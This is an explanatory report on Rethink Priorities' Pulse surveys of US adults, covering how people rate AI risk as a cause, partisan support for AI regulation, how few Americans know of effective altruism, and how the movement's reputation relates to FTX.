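Pulse also included AI risk as one of ten cause areas. One group of 2,773 people in Wave 2 rated how important each cause was, and another group of 2,835 rated how much they supported donors giving money to it. Average importance ranged from 7.4 out of 10 for climate change and farmed animal welfare to 8.9 for cancer research. AI risk was in the lower half, between 7.4 and 8.3. Respondents rated support for donations from -3 to +3. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last at 1.1, compared with 2.4 for cancer research. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change in the ratings of any cause since Wave 1.

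Low support for donations does not necessarily mean low support for regulation. People rated nuclear weapons among the most important causes, at 8.3, but were unenthusiastic about donating to reduce the danger, probably because they could not see what a charity would do. Some may also see AI safety as a job for governments or AI companies, but Pulse did not include a question about this. Even so, the score of 1.1 is well above neutral.

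### Is support for safety rules bipartisan?

In Wave 1, Democrats rated the importance of climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans rated it 5.8, but the parties barely differed on AI risk. Rethink Priorities inferred from this that safety-focused regulation could win support from both parties. The same pattern across causes appeared in Wave 2. In *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, Jacomassi groups AI risk with cancer research and mental health as causes with fairly consistent support across party lines.

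People who agree that a problem matters may still disagree about what the government should do about it. In the April 2023 poll, party made no difference to support for a research pause, but Democrats were more favourable than others to FDA-style regulation. Rethink Priorities suggested that people might have pictured the pause as something companies would impose on themselves. In Wave 2, Republicans agreed least with the stance items on risk and Democrats agreed most, with Independents in between, although Independents disliked acceleration about as much as Democrats did. So the parties differ more on AI than the cause ratings suggest. Majorities of both parties may still back the same rules, which is what Rethink Priorities' inference requires.

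Answers to direct policy questions mostly support this. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and that 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the plan by Sanders and Casar.

The gap is wider in a survey by a university centre that does not campaign on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI. 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans held this view. Perhaps some Republicans who would welcome AI rules were reluctant to criticise their own party's government. The 53% is a slim majority that a party leader's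 opposition could plausibly erase.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger.

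## What do Americans know and think of effective altruism?

Both waves of Pulse found that only 1% to 2% of US adults know what effective altruism is. Most of those people like it, but there were only a few dozen of them in Wave 1 and probably not many more in Wave 2. When people who had never heard of the movement read a short, favourable description, most responded positively and few objected.

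### How Pulse measures awareness

Respondents first see a list of terms and pick the ones they have heard of. Rethink Priorities asks anyone who picks "effective altruism" whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and those who say yes explain it in their own words. In Wave 1, a trained coder and Claude Sonnet, a language model, judged each explanation by the same criteria, and the team reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Definitions copied from websites did not count.

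An explanation meets the stringent standard if it clearly refers to a core idea of the movement, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or if it mentions people associated with the movement or its scandals. The permissive standard also accepts vaguer allusions to the core ideas, so the permissive figure includes everyone who meets the stringent standard.

In both waves, 12% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, 1% to 2% met the permissive standard, and about 1% or fewer met the stringent one. Most of those who claim to know the term evidently do not, though even 1% of American adults is more than 2.5 million people.

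The list also included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the team had invented, and 8% of adults claimed to have heard of it. Only 5% claimed to have heard of "longtermism", a real term for the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Rates this low are therefore no evidence that anybody knows a term. Subtracting the 8% from the 12% who claimed to have heard of effective altruism would not give the true awareness of it, because some phrases sound more familiar than others. Only 1% to 2% could explain effective altruism, so up to 11 of the 12 percentage points may be mistaken claims.

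Rethink Priorities had made this argument before, when YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Its response, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, suggested that people claim familiarity because they like to appear knowledgeable, or because they guess a meaning from the words and mistake the guess for knowledge. Some also confuse the term with ideas from evolutionary biology such as reciprocal altruism. In the team's own survey of October 2023, about 16% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 3% passed the permissive standard and 1% the stringent one. The same post reported that over 12% claimed to have heard of the invented term. By Wave 1, the shares claiming to have heard of the real and invented terms had both dropped by about four points. That looks more like a change in how readily respondents tick boxes than in how well known the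 movement is.

The coding can also undercount people who have heard of effective altruism. One reader of the 2023 post had known the term since their student days but learned little about it until much later. Someone like that would fail both standards if they couldn't explain effective altruism. The estimates are best understood as the share of adults who can give a recognisable description of the movement.

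Jamie E and Moss found in Wave 2 that men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism, and that awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, the highly educated and those with higher incomes. People who had attended top-ranked universities knew more about it than those who had attended other universities. The team's separate work at elite US universities suggests that awareness there could average over 10%, so the movement could be quite familiar where it recruits even though national awareness is low.

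### Attitudes among people who know the movement

| Group | Positive | Negative | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, stringent | 51% | 38% | 39 |
| Wave 1, permissive | 70% | 22% | 73 |
| Wave 2, range across both standards | 65–70% | 20–28% | – |

In a comment under his report with Jamie E, Moss counted 39 Wave 1 respondents who met the stringent standard and 34 who met only the permissive one. The percentages correspond to about 20 positive and 15 negative people in the stringent group, and about 51 positive and 16 negative in the permissive group, which includes the stringent one. Nearly all the Wave 1 respondents with negative views therefore met the stringent standard.

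One reader concluded from these figures that people like effective altruism less the more they know about it. Moss replied that the two standards measure how confident the team is that somebody has encountered the movement, and that a detailed but badly mistaken explanation can pass the stringent standard. He also said that any explanation linking effective altruism to FTX automatically passes, which adds critics to the stringent group.

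The share of the stringent group with a positive opinion rose by 14 to 19 points between the waves, from 51% to at least 65%. The Wave 1 figure comes from only 39 respondents, so its sampling error is about 16 points in either direction. If Wave 2 found stringently aware people at the same rate, it had about 45 of them, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to 21 points between the two groups, which is more than the observed rise.

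Jamie E and Moss reached the same conclusion by comparing the full range of ratings. The stringent group became slightly more favourable and the permissive group slightly less, with probabilities of superiority of 0.54 and 0.45. The researchers then shuffled the responses at random between the waves. The observed values fell at the 73rd and 13th percentiles of the shuffled results, well within the range expected by chance.

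### Does knowing about FTX turn people against effective altruism?

Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, publicly promoted effective altruism before the exchange collapsed. In Wave 1, nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining the movement. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of the critics. Without them, about 67% of the stringent group would have been positive and 20% negative, close to the Wave 2 results.

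In Wave 2, respondents also reported whether they had heard of FTX. In the stringent group, respondents who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. In the permissive group, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both differences are larger than chance would easily explain, even with such small groups.

In a comment under the Wave 2 report, Elsey warned against inferring that hearing about FTX makes people think worse of effective altruism. Some critics may know of the movement only because of FTX, so they never had a good opinion of it to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people learned of effective altruism through friends and like it, and that 30 of them have also heard of FTX. Another 10 know the movement only from news of FTX's collapse and dislike it. Then 10 of the 40 people who have heard of FTX are critics,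 compared with none of the other 30, even though FTX has not changed anybody's mind.

The Wave 1 report also raised the possibility that some respondents already disliked effective altruism and welcomed a concrete example to point to. People who follow technology and finance news may also have read more criticism of the movement in general. Measuring the effect of FTX would require an experiment that reminded a random half of respondents about it before they gave their opinion.

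Few Americans know enough to connect FTX with effective altruism. In Wave 2, 16% had heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried, both slightly fewer than in Wave 1, and hardly anybody could explain effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, people in the movement debated whether the name "effective altruism" had become too toxic to keep. The Pulse results give little evidence that it is toxic among the general public, though they can't show how politicians, journalists or potential recruits see it.

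### Reactions to a short description

At the end of the survey, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a few sentences about it. The text gave the movement's aim as finding the most effective ways to do good, for example by comparing charities' impact per dollar. It listed the movement's main concerns as global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, "such as artificial intelligence".

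In Wave 2, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. In Wave 1, 64% responded positively and 9% negatively, which leaves 27% neutral. Jamie E and Moss describe the decline as detectable but very small. Negative responses also fell slightly, so the shift was mostly from positive to neutral.

Republicans were less favourable than Democrats in both waves. The share responding positively fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans, so the gap grew from 14 to 17 points. Only 10% of Republicans responded negatively in Wave 2. Older people and those with less education were also less favourable than average. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults were more favourable than average but less likely to know of effective altruism. Jamie E and Moss suggested that the movement might benefit from reaching more of them, but added that these groups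 might like other altruistic causes even more.

The description makes approval easy because it is hard to object to finding the most effective ways of doing good, and the text doesn't mention sacrifice, scandal or any cause that would have to go without money. Everyone read the same text, so the results can't show whether naming AI made the description more or less attractive.

Opinion was much less favourable when Rethink Priorities asked half of the Wave 1 sample about a demanding proposal, that most Americans could give 10% of their income to charities helping people in low-income countries and that doing so would be morally good. More people disagreed than agreed, and strong disagreement was over three times as common as strong agreement, though the forceful wording probably contributed to this. Few donors act on the milder idea of comparing charities. About 54% of adults had given to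 charity in the past year, but only 2% of donors had used a recognised charity evaluator. Nearly all of that 2% named Charity Navigator, and just two respondents named GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities.

### OpenAI and the movement's own organisations

In Wave 2, 62% of adults had heard of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, up seven points from Wave 1. Similar shares had heard of Doctors Without Borders (63%) and the Gates Foundation (59%). Recognition of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rose from about 16% to 18%. Pulse classes OpenAI as "EA-related" because effective altruism has links with AI safety and some current or former board members were reportedly motivated by its principles. But people know OpenAI for its products, so recognition of the company doesn't measure awareness of effective altruism.

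Claimed awareness of organisations closer to the movement was low, at 6% for GiveWell, 4% for Open Philanthropy, under 3% for Giving What We Can, which promotes giving pledges, and about 1% for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Respondents claimed to have heard of Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers well known within the movement, about as often as they claimed to have heard of Jim Spacer, a person the team had made up.

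Even these figures are probably too high. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, was the best-known organisation associated with effective altruism in Wave 1. This surprised one reader, who wondered whether people were thinking of the pop group The Human League. Moss thought it more likely that they had confused it with the Humane Society. Pulse checked people's claims to have heard of an organisation only for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, by asking them to choose what it does from a list, and awareness fell in both cases.

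### Which descriptions do people like best?

*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), a separate study by Rethink Priorities, used three pilot surveys, two in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, to examine how much wording matters.

In the first, about 1,400 US adults saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the other was about threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally preferred the moderate versions. The difference was large for farmed animals and for the welfare of possible digital minds, but absent for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities put AI risk in neither group. Any difference for AI risk would be hard to attribute to the word "extinction", since only the moderate description mentions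 regulation.

In the second survey, about 2,100 US adults rated terms alone, descriptions alone, or both together. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three conditions, and "longtermism" did poorly in all three. Most other unfamiliar terms got better ratings when people read what they meant, because fewer people gave a neutral answer. Longtermism remained unpopular even when explained, so its obscure name is not the only problem.

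In the third survey, about 1,200 UK adults rated seven ideas and causes, each presented with a name and a description. AI safety scored 6.00 on a seven-point scale and catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, ahead of effective giving at 5.65 and longtermism at 4.75. The probability of superiority for AI safety was 0.61 against effective giving and 0.78 against longtermism. AI safety and catastrophic risk reduction were also the topics respondents most wanted to learn more about. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, had wrongly expected both effective giving and pandemic preparedness to beat AI safety on the measures they forecast.

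This seems to conflict with Pulse, where AI risk tied for last place as a cause for donations. But the UK survey did not include favourites such as cancer research, and people can like the idea of AI safety without wanting to fund it. The term "AI safety" also describes something desirable, unlike "AI risk". Rethink Priorities cautioned against relying heavily on the pilots until larger studies had tested more wordings. Moss added that each person rated several items, which encourages comparison, while people who see a real campaign usually see only one name for it.

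### Has Pulse changed any decisions?

Vasco Grilo, a reader on the EA Forum, asked in a comment on Rethink Priorities' Wave 2 report on causes how Pulse had influenced funders and Rethink Priorities itself. Elsey replied that funders and charities had requested a handful of questions in each wave and had found the answers valuable. He had also seen the findings, especially those on AI, come up in wider discussions. He believed the low awareness figures had changed how far some organisations, including Rethink Priorities, thought the movement reached, and he expected the data to become more useful as trends emerged. Grilo said he would still like to hear about concrete decisions that Pulse had influenced.

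James Herbert, a co-director of EA Netherlands, said the awareness findings had prompted his organisation to commission similar research in the Netherlands, and that it had already moved some resources towards reaching new audiences. He reasoned that the movement might be losing most potential members before they ever heard of it.

Pulse was probably only part of the reason EA Netherlands focused on outreach. The group had shown interest in awareness data before Wave 1, in the comments on the 2023 post about YouGov. In *EA Netherlands*, their review of 2025, Herbert and mariekedev (2026) attribute the focus to their own experience that the programmes worked well for participants but reached too few people. Paid advertising helped triple applications to the introductory course, and the number of people completing it rose from 36 to 87.

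Rethink Priorities also conducted the Dutch survey, whose early results put genuine awareness at 0.5% to 1.5%, similar to the American figure. That is between 89,000 and 267,000 people, of whom about 750 are actively involved. Herbert and mariekedev concluded from this gap that reach was not yet the main constraint. They planned to keep investing in outreach in 2026 but to put new resources into in-person events that would help newcomers stay. The low conversion rate is weaker evidence for this plan than it may seem, since many people who have heard of a movement will never want to join it. Their better evidence came from 24 interviews with participants in the group's activities. These interviews identified community belonging and meeting in person as important to the group's influence.
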